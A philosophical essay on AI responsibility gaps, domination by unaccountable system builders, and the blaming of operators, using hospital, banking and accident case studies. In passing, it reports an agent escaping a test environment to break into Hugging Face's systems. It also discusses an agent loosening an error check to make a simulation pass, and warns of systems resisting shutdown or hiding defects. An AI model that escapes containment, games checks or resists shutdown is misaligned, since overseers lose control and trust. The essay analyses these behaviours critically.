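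Sparrow compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He accepted that an officer who fires artillery is responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, and he thought the weapons of 2007 were similar. But he was writing about future weapons that would really choose their own targets. In his view, punishing a machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us, so that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would count as a person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person's life at risk.

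The argument therefore depends on a middle category, in which the weapon is independent enough to relieve the officer of responsibility but not independent enough to bear responsibility itself. Sparrow's example is child soldiers, who make their own decisions without fully understanding what is wrong with those decisions. The example may work against him, because most people would severely blame a commander who sent a twelve-year-old to fight, and would hardly blame the commander less because the child chose whom to shoot.

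### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems with different causes. The culpability gap is the one Matthias and Sparrow described, in which something goes wrong and everyone has a good excuse. Automated driving makes this more likely. A crash may involve the driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, data from many other drivers, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. Perhaps nobody involved could reasonably have predicted it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can rely on such excuses will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to be compensated.

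A moral accountability gap arises when people become less able to explain their own conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program, for instance, may be unable to tell a patient how she reached her diagnosis. The gap can exist even if the diagnosis is correct and nobody deserves blame.

The public accountability gap concerns officials who owe explanations to a forum such as a parliament or court. Case workers who met citizens in person used to have considerable discretion. Software moves much of it to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and rarely meet citizens. Virginia Eubanks has described private contractors in the United States who could not or would not explain the failures of their welfare software.

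The active responsibility gap concerns the duty to prevent future harm. Some people who design or use a system do not recognise this duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their ill effects is not her job. Others recognise the duty but lack the training or the courage to fulfil it, such as soldiers whose superiors press them to use a new weapon illegally.

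Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, objects to treating these as parts of one problem. He reserves the term "responsibility gap" for a mismatch between how much responsibility we strongly feel someone should bear and how much our theories let us assign. A law that made AI systems easier to explain might improve public accountability without narrowing the culpability gap.

The hospital's managers could publish the agent's ranking, write a duty to explain into the software contract, and train the night staff, all without settling who was to blame for the tumour. If they do none of this, they are responsible for leaving three of the four gaps open.

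### Whether control over the release is enough

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon sort the responses to the culpability gap into three groups. Some philosophers argue that someone meets the usual conditions for culpability after all. Others say that nobody is responsible and we should treat the harm as an accident. A third group would change the conditions.

Johannes Himmelreich takes the first approach, rejecting the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. A similar argument applies to the hospital's director, who does not choose which patients the agent cancels but decides whether it runs, what it may do and how often someone checks it. People already reason this way about a drunk driver, who may have no control over his car once it skids but could have taken a taxi.

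Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either the harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller concede that some gaps exist but compare them to the collapse of a well-built bridge. Society accepts that nobody is at fault for an occasional collapse if the builders took every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller would ask developers to reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person, and to keep the failure rate as low as technology allows.

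In the second version of the hospital case, the engineers could not have predicted that the agent would prefer people who answer texts quickly. But they knew that it would learn from its results, and that those results measured cost. If nobody arranged a regular check on which patients were losing their operations, that omission was careless, even though nobody foresaw the exact pattern. If they arranged sensible checks and still missed the pattern, the case looks more like the bridge.

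An incident in July 2026 supports this reasoning. An agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions, which no human had directed individually. The agent escaped through a vulnerability that nobody knew about. But OpenAI had told it to find and exploit weaknesses in software, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. Although OpenAI's staff could not have known about that flaw, they could have expected an agent with this task to look for one.

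Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that anyone who appeals to reasonable precautions assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Builders know from long experience what makes a bridge safe, but there is no agreement yet on what counts as enough care with a system whose behaviour emerges in use. The legal scholar Ryan Calo has argued that familiar assumptions about what a defendant could foresee may not apply to such systems. This is a good reason to expect hard cases, but it does not rule out a standard.

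Another objection concerns how much blame people deserve. Suppose the director skipped one monthly check. That is a small fault, and a director elsewhere who did the same may have harmed nobody. It seems too harsh to blame him for a patient's death and too lenient to blame him only for missing a check. Under Da Silva's definition, a gap can exist when people deserve some blame but less than the harm seems to call for. The appeal to control over the release therefore leaves a smaller gap than Matthias feared, but may not remove it.

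### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that sometimes nobody is blameworthy, but thinks computing professionals must still take responsibility for the systems they develop, because their own agency has a special connection to what those systems do. He calls this vicarious responsibility. For example, a parent whose toddler breaks a neighbour's window will apologise and offer to pay, even if she was watching the child carefully. Goetze also worries that technologists will accept praise when their systems do well, but use the uncertainty about responsibility to avoid putting things right when the systems do harm.

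It is less clear that the duty should fall mainly on professionals. An engineer who trained one part of the hospital's agent may have opposed its release and lost the argument to a sales director, who had less connection to the software but more power over whether anyone used it.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for anything an autonomous weapon does, as a condition of taking the post. Maximilian Kiener argues that if the commander was at fault, she deserves blame whether or not she agreed to it. If she was not at fault, her agreement cannot make blame fitting, just as nobody deserves hatred merely because he asks for it. Kiener thinks she can still make herself answerable, before or after the harm, by declaring that she is, much as a patient gives permission by consenting.

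In the hospital, the chief executive could tell the woman's family to bring their questions to him, and he would then owe them answers. This would not make him guilty, and Kiener admits that the effect may be limited. The chief executive may also prefer to say nothing, especially if lawyers are advising him. People with little power are easier to press into such declarations than powerful people. A regulator could deal with this by refusing to license any system until a named senior person has agreed to answer for it.

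### Whether some gaps are welcome

John Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some moral choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. If a hospital has 31 more patients than it can treat, whoever chooses between them must live with the choice. Danaher suggests a machine could relieve people of this burden, but only if we accept that there may be nobody to blame afterwards.

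This seems most persuasive when the options are equally bad and everyone knows in advance that a machine will choose. But the director would probably welcome the relief too. The shortage resulted partly from decisions about staff and money, and a family that accepts the choice between patients as tragic may stop asking about those decisions.

Peter Königs accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that autonomous systems create responsibility gaps, but he doubts that the gaps are a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, answers that a gap that isn't a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne is right if a gap means a harm for which someone should be responsible but nobody is. Königs can then restate his point by denying that someone should be responsible for every harm a machine does. We would still have to decide case by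 case whether someone should be.

### A machine with nothing to lose

Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant think the debate has concentrated on the wrong conditions for responsibility. Psychologists have found that people also have limited control over their actions and limited insight into them, yet we still hold one another responsible. Vallor and Vierkant think the real difference between people and machines is vulnerability. The person who is harmed can suffer, and so can a human wrongdoer who has to face her, but a machine cannot.

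DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, makes a more practical version of this argument. He imagines a scientist trying to rescue a failed physics simulation. She could make it finish by loosening a check that reveals errors, but she knows her colleagues may find out and it could damage her career. An AI agent with the same task has no career to damage, and although engineers can retrain it or switch it off afterward, that prospect gives it no personal reason to hesitate. He calls this difference accountability asymmetry.

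AI agents have nothing at stake, but neither do autopilots, and we hold the people and companies behind autopilots responsible. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but adds that a company's fear of liability affects what an agent does only if the company responds with controls, such as restricted permissions and independent review. He also warns against giving machines something to lose, since a system that tried to preserve itself might resist shutdown or hide its defects.

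None of this shows that nobody is responsible for what the hospital's agent did, but the hospital gave up a safeguard by using it. A clerk who had to cancel 31 operations by hand might have noticed the word "tumour" on a form and gone to find a doctor, if only because she would have to explain the cancellations later.

Oimann and Tollon trace part of the disagreement about responsibility gaps to an older dispute about what makes someone responsible. Some philosophers think it depends on facts about the person, such as her control and knowledge. Others follow Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that it depends on our practices of holding one another responsible, including attitudes such as resentment. Oimann and Tollon found no author who combined the second view with a belief in responsibility gaps. That makes sense, because if practices determine who is responsible, people can close a gap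 by changing them. But a response such as blame still has to be fitting, so the night coordinator would not become responsible just because everyone agreed to blame her.

### Meaningful human control

Designers can try to ensure, before any harm occurs, that someone will be responsible for it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

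Neither condition requires someone to approve every action. A hospital agent could cancel operations at night and still meet both, provided it gave priority to medical urgency and a doctor who understood the ranking had accepted responsibility for it. Giving a person a button may not be enough to meet either condition. The coordinator had one she could press, but she did not know how the agent ranked patients, and the agent did not respond to anything a nurse would care about.

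The agent in the original case failed on tracking, because being easy to rebook is not a medical reason for a patient to wait longer. It failed on tracing, because no single person knew both how it ranked patients and that the approval step was gone.

However, the tracking condition does not settle whose reasons count. If the director wants to save money and the agent saves money, it tracks his reasons well, but the patients may be worse off than with a clumsier system. Tracking is also hard to verify in an opaque system, which may respond to urgency in every test but to something that merely resembles it in real use. An organisation can also satisfy the tracing condition on paper by sending a junior employee on a course and naming her as responsible. She could then become a moral crumple zone, someone with little control who takes the blame when the system fails.

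Competition can also weaken human control. Sparrow expected commanders to drop human approval once enemy weapons became too fast for it, and noted that radio links to an operator are an obvious target. In the hospital, the wish to save staff time was enough to weaken human control.

### Many hands and one committee

Sometimes responsibility is hard to assign because many people were involved. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that denies that AI necessarily creates responsibility gaps, attributes the disaster to a crew member who was asleep and had left the doors open, another person who had not checked them, and the ship's poor design. The chapter describes this as a problem of knowledge, because several people were responsible but it is very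 hard to work out who was responsible for what.

The philosopher Philip Pettit interpreted the same disaster differently. As Da Silva recounts, the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts identified no individual whose fault seemed serious enough. Pettit argues that even with perfect knowledge, the blame that individuals deserve may add up to less than the disaster seems to call for.

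Pettit and Christian List studied a puzzle about group decisions that makes this easier to see. Suppose a software company has a three-member release committee that must release the hospital agent if and only if the testing and the safeguards are both adequate. The members vote as follows.

| Member | Is the testing adequate? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Does the member think release is justified? |
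|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each condition, both pass by two to one, and the company releases the agent. If it votes directly on release, the proposal fails by two to one. The majority's opinions on the two conditions and on release contradict one another, although each member's opinions are consistent. If there were a third condition and each member rejected a different one, all three conditions would pass even though every member thought the release was wrong.

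List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can accept any consistent set of opinions, give every member equal weight, treat every question in the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent result. The company has to give up at least one of these, usually by deciding in advance whether the votes on the conditions or the vote on release will count.

Suppose the agent harms patients and both the testing and the safeguards turn out to have been inadequate. Each of the three then has at least a partial excuse. Ben can say he thought the safeguards were inadequate and never believed the company should release the agent. Carla can say the same about the testing. Asha did support the release, but she was one of three, and she may have weighed the evidence carefully.

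These excuses are weaker than they look. Ben's vote decided the question of testing, Carla's decided the question of safeguards, and both knew the rule. If they had talked for five minutes, they would have discovered that most of the committee opposed the release and could have asked for another vote. They may not deserve blame for their opinions about the evidence, but they can deserve it for standing by while the company did something they both thought was wrong.

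### Companies as agents

Pettit concludes from such cases that a company consistently following its conditions has a view about release that may differ from the view of most of the people who decided. He thinks a group can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, has the information and understanding to judge the options, and has enough control to act on its judgement. Many companies seem to meet these requirements. The company in the example has staff who examine evidence and rules about what to do with it, and it can withdraw the software.

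This helps with harms like those of the ferry, where individual faults were small but the organisation as a whole was careless. The company can be to blame for having a committee that never compares its members' overall views, even if each member behaved acceptably. All three members may have left by the time the patients complain, but the company can still open its files, apologise and change the agent.

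Sparrow thought we could not hold a machine responsible because it cannot suffer, but a company can't suffer either. Anyone who agrees with him and accepts corporate responsibility must explain why a company qualifies and an AI agent does not. One answer is that a company can lose money, customers and its licence, and it acts through people who care about these things and can understand why the patients are angry. This answer implies that a company run almost entirely by AI agents would be a less suitable target for blame than an ordinary one.

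Blaming the company is unsatisfactory if it replaces blaming individuals. Shareholders and junior staff may end up paying for a fine while the executives who rushed the release keep their bonuses. Pettit's argument does not require that replacement, because a company can be responsible as an agent while its chief executive is separately responsible for ignoring Carla's memo about the tests.

### What the people who release a system still have to answer for

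A person can contribute to a particular harm without being to blame for it. If the engineers took proper care and could not have known that the agent would favour people who answer texts quickly, it would be unfair to treat them as if they had chosen those patients. The same applies to a committee member who examined the evidence honestly but reached the wrong conclusion.

The excuse does not cover the decision to release the agent. Whoever made that decision knew, or could easily have learned, that the agent would behave in ways nobody could predict. They had to judge whether the benefits justified that unpredictability, and others can ask how they reached that judgement. They also had to warn the hospital about known dangers, as Matthias acknowledged in his footnote, and provide a way to notice and stop harm. If they kept the tests short to avoid finding problems, their ignorance is their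 own fault.

After the release, the company must still find out what happened to the patients and correct the ranking, even if no one was to blame. Liability law determines whether it must also pay compensation.

It also matters whether the gap was foreseeable. If the company's managers realise beforehand that nobody will be able to explain or answer for a harm the agent causes, they cannot later present the lack of an answer as bad luck. Sparrow thought such knowledge made it wrong to use a weapon. For a hospital agent, a total ban seems too strict, since faster scheduling may save more patients than it harms. But the managers would at least need a reason for using it that they could give to the patients.

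Matthias defended the lung cancer program partly by arguing that society as a whole decides to accept a risky technology when its benefits outweigh the risks. In the hospital, a company and a director accepted the risk on their own, and 31 patients bore it without being asked. Matthias has since paid more attention to this imbalance, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, as well as rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

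## When power over AI does not have to answer to those it affects

The 31 patients would have had grounds for complaint even if the agent had never cancelled the wrong operation. With the approval step off, the director could change how the agent treated them whenever he liked, and they would not have known or been able to stop him. Philip Pettit thinks living under such power makes people less free, even if nobody ever uses it against them.

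### The kindly master

*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) compares three theories of what makes a choice free. Thomas Hobbes thought a person is unfree only when something prevents her from doing what she wants. Isaiah Berlin objected that on this view a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, including doors the person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut a door at will. If there is one, the person gets through only because the doorkeeper lets her.

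Pettit takes this idea from the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome. Its standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, so that the master interferes with him less and less. If freedom meant only being left alone, this slave would become freer as he got better at pleasing his master. Republicans say that his life has improved, but they call his condition domination because he still has a master.

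A benevolent ruler is like the kindly master. He may govern well for thirty years, but his subjects still depend on his continuing to want to, and they have a reason to flatter him and keep quiet about his mistakes. Joseph Priestley argued similarly in 1769 that if England could make the lightly governed American colonies pay one penny, it could make them pay their last.

A ruler can wrong people whom he treats well. If he could submit to a parliament or a court and refuses, he is choosing to keep his subjects dependent on his goodwill. Pettit accepts that someone can hold such power without wanting it, such as a husband whose country's laws give him authority over his wife.

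Someone can have power over another person without dominating them. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, even if she pleads. When she asks for them at midnight and he refuses, he interferes with her choice, but on her own instructions. Pettit thinks a state can likewise tax and police its citizens without dominating them if they share equally in controlling how it does so.

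According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he and other republicans hold that only external checks reduce domination, because a party that restrains itself can usually stop doing so. On this view, the developer's promise to use its position responsibly gives patients no more freedom if the developer alone decides whether to keep it. That seems a little too strict. A public promise, unlike a private resolution, can create a weak external check, because a company that breaks it may lose customers.

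### How much domination

The political theorist Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, defines domination as dependence on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power. He measures its degree by how dependent the weaker party is, how far the stronger party's power reaches, and how arbitrary that power is. Dependence is largely a matter of how hard it would be to leave the relationship.

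The woman with the tumour scores high on all three. She cannot easily find another surgeon, the hospital's decisions may determine whether she lives, and she has no way to question them. A man waiting for a new knee depends less on the same hospital because he has private insurance and could go elsewhere next week, and the hospital can do less to him.

Lovett and Pettit disagree about what makes power arbitrary. In his earlier work, Lovett held that power is not arbitrary if effective, commonly known rules reliably constrain it, even if the people under it had no say in the rules. He imagined a dominant group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The society would still be unjust, but Lovett thought it would contain less domination. Pettit holds that power is arbitrary unless the people under it have a share in controlling it.

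Suppose the hospital published its ranking and followed it exactly, including the rule that patients who are easiest to rebook lose their operations first. By Lovett's test, the patients would be less dominated than before, but by Pettit's, little would change until they had some way to get the rule changed. Many proposals for transparent AI go no further than Lovett's test, since they would have rules published and followed but give the people affected no way to change them.

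### Maas's argument about machine learning

Jonne Maas, a philosopher of technology, applied these ideas to AI systems in *Machine learning and power relations* (2022). She starts from Pettit's view that domination requires power that is both superior and unaccountable, and argues that the people who shape a machine-learning system tend to have such power over the people it affects. Those who shape it include the deployer and everyone involved in development, from managers to programmers and outside experts.

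Maas borrows an account of dependence from Cristiano Castelfranchi to show that the power is superior. One person depends on another when she has a goal, lacks the skill, resources or opportunity to achieve it, and the other can achieve it for her. The other person then has power over her because he can decide whether she reaches her goal. Maas's example is a bank that uses software to decide who gets a loan by comparing new applicants with earlier ones. The applicant cannot approve her own loan but the bank can, so she depends on the bank and, through the software, on the people who built it.

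Dependence on the people who shape AI systems proves little by itself, since people also depend on bakers for bread. The argument also needs the claim that nobody can properly hold those who shape the systems to account. Maas gives the familiar reasons that these systems learn and are opaque. If a bank refused most past loan applicants from one postcode, its software may learn to refuse new ones from there. Using those refusals as further data then strengthens the pattern. An applicant who does not know that her postcode counted against her can hardly complain about it.

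Maas concludes that such systems create a potential for domination, and how much of it there is depends on the case. She varies the loan example in three ways, which correspond to Lovett's measures:

- **The number of banks.** If there is only one bank, the applicant depends on it entirely. With several, a refusal from one matters less.
- **The borrower's need.** Someone who wants spare money in her account loses little if the bank refuses. Someone who needs the loan to support her family or buy a house may lose a great deal.
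- **A named person.** If the bank makes one person responsible for everything the software produces, there is at least some legal accountability.

The first two variations also affect each other. If a borrower can easily switch to an equally good lender, even a capricious bank has little power over her, however much she needs the money. The three measures therefore seem to multiply rather than add, because when one is near zero, little domination remains. This is only a rough comparison, not a formula for calculating domination. Pettit lists several other ways domination can vary, such as whether the stronger party's advantage is lasting or just momentary luck.

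The third variation depends on what the named person can do. Applicants have a reason to write to her if she can see why the software refused a loan and can overturn the refusal. If she can only sign letters of apology, they know whom to contact, but the bank's power over them is unchanged.

### Whether the argument needs a responsibility gap

Maas supports her second step partly by citing Matthias's responsibility gap, so readers who agree with Hindriks and Veluwenkamp that no such gaps exist might reject her conclusion.

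People can be dominated even when it is clear who is responsible for what is done to them. Everyone on a plantation knew who had ordered a whipping, and the slave owner was plainly to blame for it. The slave was dominated because no court would hear him. A bank manager might score applicants with a one-page table that he wrote himself and fully understands. If applicants cannot see the table and no ombudsman or judge can question it, he has unaccountable power over them, even though no machine learning is involved.

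A responsibility gap can also exist without much domination. Suppose a bank's software learned to penalise an applicant's postcode, although nobody was careless. If the applicant can take her refusal to an ombudsman who can order the bank to reconsider, the bank has to answer to her even though nobody deserves blame.

The argument therefore requires that the shapers can act without anyone being able to challenge or sanction them. Maas's later work, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), fits this reading. It traces domination through AI to three sources: the shapers' superior power to make decisions, technical limits that create gaps in accountability, and social structures that strengthen the shapers while making it harder for others to challenge them. Only the second source involves accountability gaps.

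Opacity still matters, because a person cannot contest reasons that she cannot discover. The MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises a paper in which Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and warns that opaque systems may make this impossible. But opacity is often partly a choice. If the bank could have used a simpler model but chose one that nobody can explain, it has made itself harder to question.

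### Whether a scattered group can dominate anyone

So many people help build an AI system that each one's influence may be negligible, but Maas argues that they have power as a group.

This reply leads to the coalition problem, a difficulty Keith Dowding raised about theories of domination in general. Whatever someone wants to do, some group of people could stop her if they acted together. If that were enough to dominate her, everyone would be dominated all the time, and it would make no sense to call domination an injustice.

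Pettit and Christian List answer that a group dominates only if it is organised enough to act as one agent. The students in a lecture hall could drive out their professor if they all tried, but they have no plan to, so he has little to worry about. Lovett holds that what he calls latent teams, whose members have solved the problem of acting together or are about to, can dominate too. When a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, the diners and staff may never have discussed him, yet each can expect the others to help throw him out.

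A bank and the company that supplies its software are both organised agents, and they may work closely together under a contract. But Maas notes that credit-scoring systems often use open-source code by programmers who have never heard of the bank. These programmers influence the result but cannot act together against an applicant, so it is misleading to say that they dominate her. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the bank dominates the applicant if it can refuse her without having to answer for it, and that the supplier does too if it can change the scoring on its own.

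That leaves harms that no organised agent controls. If every bank and landlord in the country relies on similar credit histories, someone with a bad one may be refused everywhere even though nobody planned it. Dorothea Gädeke thinks that social systems can themselves dominate people in such cases, whereas Pettit thinks they make it easier for particular agents to do so. Their disagreement is close to the one between Hayward and Lukes about the bed shortage.

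### Consent, exit and ordinary law

Someone with more faith in markets could say that the applicant chose to apply, can try another bank, and can sue if the first one broke the law. William Paley raised a more general doubt in 1785, and several philosophers have since developed it. They think that talk of domination is an obscure way of describing how secure people are from interference. On this view, the customers of a bank that almost never treats anyone unfairly are secure and lack nothing that matters.

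Republicans partly accept the point about exit. Competition makes people less dependent, as Maas's example shows, and some republicans welcome well-ordered markets for this reason. But competition among AI providers mostly benefits the organisations that buy from them. A hospital that dislikes its scheduling agent can switch to another developer, while its patients remain with the hospital. If ten banks buy the same scoring software, all ten can refuse an applicant on the same basis.

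Even if providers differ, people may be unable to avoid all of them. Alex Gourevitch describes how nineteenth-century labour republicans argued that workers who owned no land or tools had to accept some master, even if they could choose which. The economist Yanis Varoufakis describes something similar in warehouses where software assigns work and cuts the hours of people who fall behind. Workers there typically cannot contest the software's decisions. They can resign, but that helps them only if there are better jobs nearby.

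Consent seems to matter most when the person giving it keeps some control, as Andrea does when she can get her keys back the next day. A customer who accepts terms that the company can rewrite at any time is in a weaker position. The 31 patients never consented to the agent.

The appeal to ordinary law is more persuasive. The republican tradition holds that good laws create freedom, so a law that lets applicants find out why a bank refused them and get an unfair refusal reversed can satisfy both a liberal and a republican. Whether existing law does this is a question of fact. For example, a ban on discrimination by postcode helps only if someone can find out that the software used the postcode.

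Critics of republicanism are also right that being able to harm someone is not enough to dominate them. A very strong neighbour could beat up everyone in the street, but we don't think he dominates them if the police would arrest him for it. Maas overstates her case when she says that any potential for domination is problematic. Parents have a lot of unchecked power over small children, and family life is still worth having. Checks also have drawbacks. If every patient could appeal before the hospital moved an operation, the appeals might delay urgent cases. Domination is a reason to want checks on those who control AI, but it has to be weighed against other reasons.

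### What would justify the power

Lazar asks what could make power over others acceptable. He argues that good results are not enough, because power is open to objection even when its holder uses it well. It can still restrict individual freedom, put people in unequal relationships, and prevent a community from shaping its own affairs. His three standards therefore concern what the power is for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it.

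The hospital's agent would meet the first standard if it ranked patients by medical need. The second requires the hospital to treat similar patients alike, explain its decisions, let patients contest them, and be open to review. The third requires the ranking to come from someone with the authority to decide it, perhaps the hospital's doctors or a public health body. A software company could answer every question from patients and still lack that authority. Maas's demand for accountability mainly concerns the second standard.

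Lazar's example is the contact-tracing apps of the Covid-19 pandemic. A central record of people's close contacts could have helped health authorities with manual tracing, but would have reduced privacy. To work well on most phones, the apps needed a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had designed, and the companies chose a decentralised version that could not support manual tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they balanced privacy and public health correctly, but he argues that the choice belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

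This is a good example of a private decision with public effects, and it shows why people disagree about who should decide. A central record of everyone's contacts would have given governments new power over citizens, and some people will be glad that someone could refuse to help build it. A republican who worries about domination by companies must also worry about domination by states.

Lazar asks more of institutions that matter more in people's lives. A small lender with many competitors would need less public authority for its decisions than a company whose search engine or social network shapes what billions of people know.

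### Two ways to reduce domination

If domination requires power that is both superior and unaccountable, removing either feature would end it. Maas considers both options but rejects equalising power as unrealistic, because it would require everyone to take part as developer, deployer and affected person, and many people have neither the technical knowledge nor the wish to do so.

Patients can gain power over a hospital without writing software. Two hundred hospitals negotiating together could insist on a different ranking, and a patients' association could threaten to campaign against the existing one. These measures would reduce the developer's advantage without making anyone its equal.

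Equal power may not solve the problem either. Andreas Schmidt imagines two equally good gunslingers in a lawless place, each able to kill the other if he draws first. Schmidt thinks that each dominates the other, and Lovett has since dropped his requirement that domination involve unequal power. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, Callum Zavos MacRae replies that the gunslingers are at each other's mercy, but that a complaint of domination is about unequal status. He also describes why being at someone's mercy is easy to confuse with being dominated. If Schmidt is right, the ability to retaliate is not enough to check the other side's power, and the patients' association and the developer would still need rules to protect each from the other.

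Maas therefore turns to accountability, both in institutions and in individual projects. She doubts that ethical guidelines do much, since companies can adopt them for publicity. She thinks internal checks are insufficient, for the reason Pettit gives, and that outsiders must be able to inspect the system. She also wants affected people to take part in designing and testing it, so that they can object before the developer has settled everything. For the loan software, residents of the postcode might have asked why it used addresses at all. She is more cautious in her 2025 dissertation, where she warns that more explainable systems and voluntary consultation are not enough if the surrounding law and economy still favour the developer.

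In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, the political philosopher Uğur Aytac proposes that boards of randomly selected citizens govern the algorithms of large online platforms. He prefers these boards to state regulation and market competition, mainly because they would limit the companies without giving governments too much power. The proposal goes some way towards meeting Lazar's third standard and addressing the worry about states.

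Aytac starts with platforms because they can interfere with the political debate through which citizens contest power. In an article on social media companies, Aytac argues that they dominate people as citizens for this reason. By contrast, a bank that unfairly refuses a loan does not usually also control the places where its customers would complain.

It is less obvious that every hospital or bank needs such a board. Members chosen by lot would also need time, pay and expert advice, and much of what they knew about an algorithm would come from the company that built it. If the company could choose what to show them, it would keep much of the power the board was meant to take away.

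## How blame moves from those in control to operators, users and the machine

People who control a system without outside checks can also influence who takes the blame when it does harm. After the 31 cancellations, the hospital's director could say that a coordinator was on duty that night and had a stop button, that the software chose the patients, or that the developer's contract required the hospital to check its output. The developer could reply that its agent had behaved in a way nobody expected. Each of these claims might be partly true, but an inquiry that accepted any one of them as the full explanation might never ask who removed the approval step.

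### The person nearest the machine

A car's crumple zone absorbs some of the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the reverse often happens in automated systems, where the nearest person absorbs the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

Her nuclear example is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and water drained away. The backup supply also failed, because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and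 switched off the emergency pumps.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated it described problems throughout the plant, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators did make it worse, but managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

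Elish's aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and gave control to the pilots in a mode without the usual protections. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up instead of lowering it, and the plane slowed until its wings could no longer hold it up. The design of the controls made this mistake harder to notice, because neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his stick. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

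American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

Elish draws on decades of research to explain why people perform badly in this role. Blame usually reaches them in four steps:

1. An organisation automates the routine work and keeps a person to watch the machine.
2. With little to do, the person pays less attention and gets out of practice.
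3. The machine meets a situation that it cannot handle and returns control at short notice, when the task is hardest.
4. The rules make the person the final authority, so investigators treat what happens next as her mistake.

In aviation, regulations complete the shift of blame to the pilot. An American rule, unchanged for decades, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the plane then crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have failed.

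Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer, and she does not conclude that it is a mistake. She studied what the press and investigators said after a few famous accidents, so her evidence can't show how often people blame the operator. Other researchers have since used surveys and experiments to test this.

She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but indicated that it hadn't, so the technician gave the patient more. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish thinks operators are most at risk of being blamed just after a highly publicised accident, when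 journalists need an explanation and the investigation has barely begun.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a car running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency, had been looking down. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

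Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, said in a preliminary report that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled when it was driving. According to an account that Elish cites, the Volvo's brakes would otherwise have stopped the car in time.

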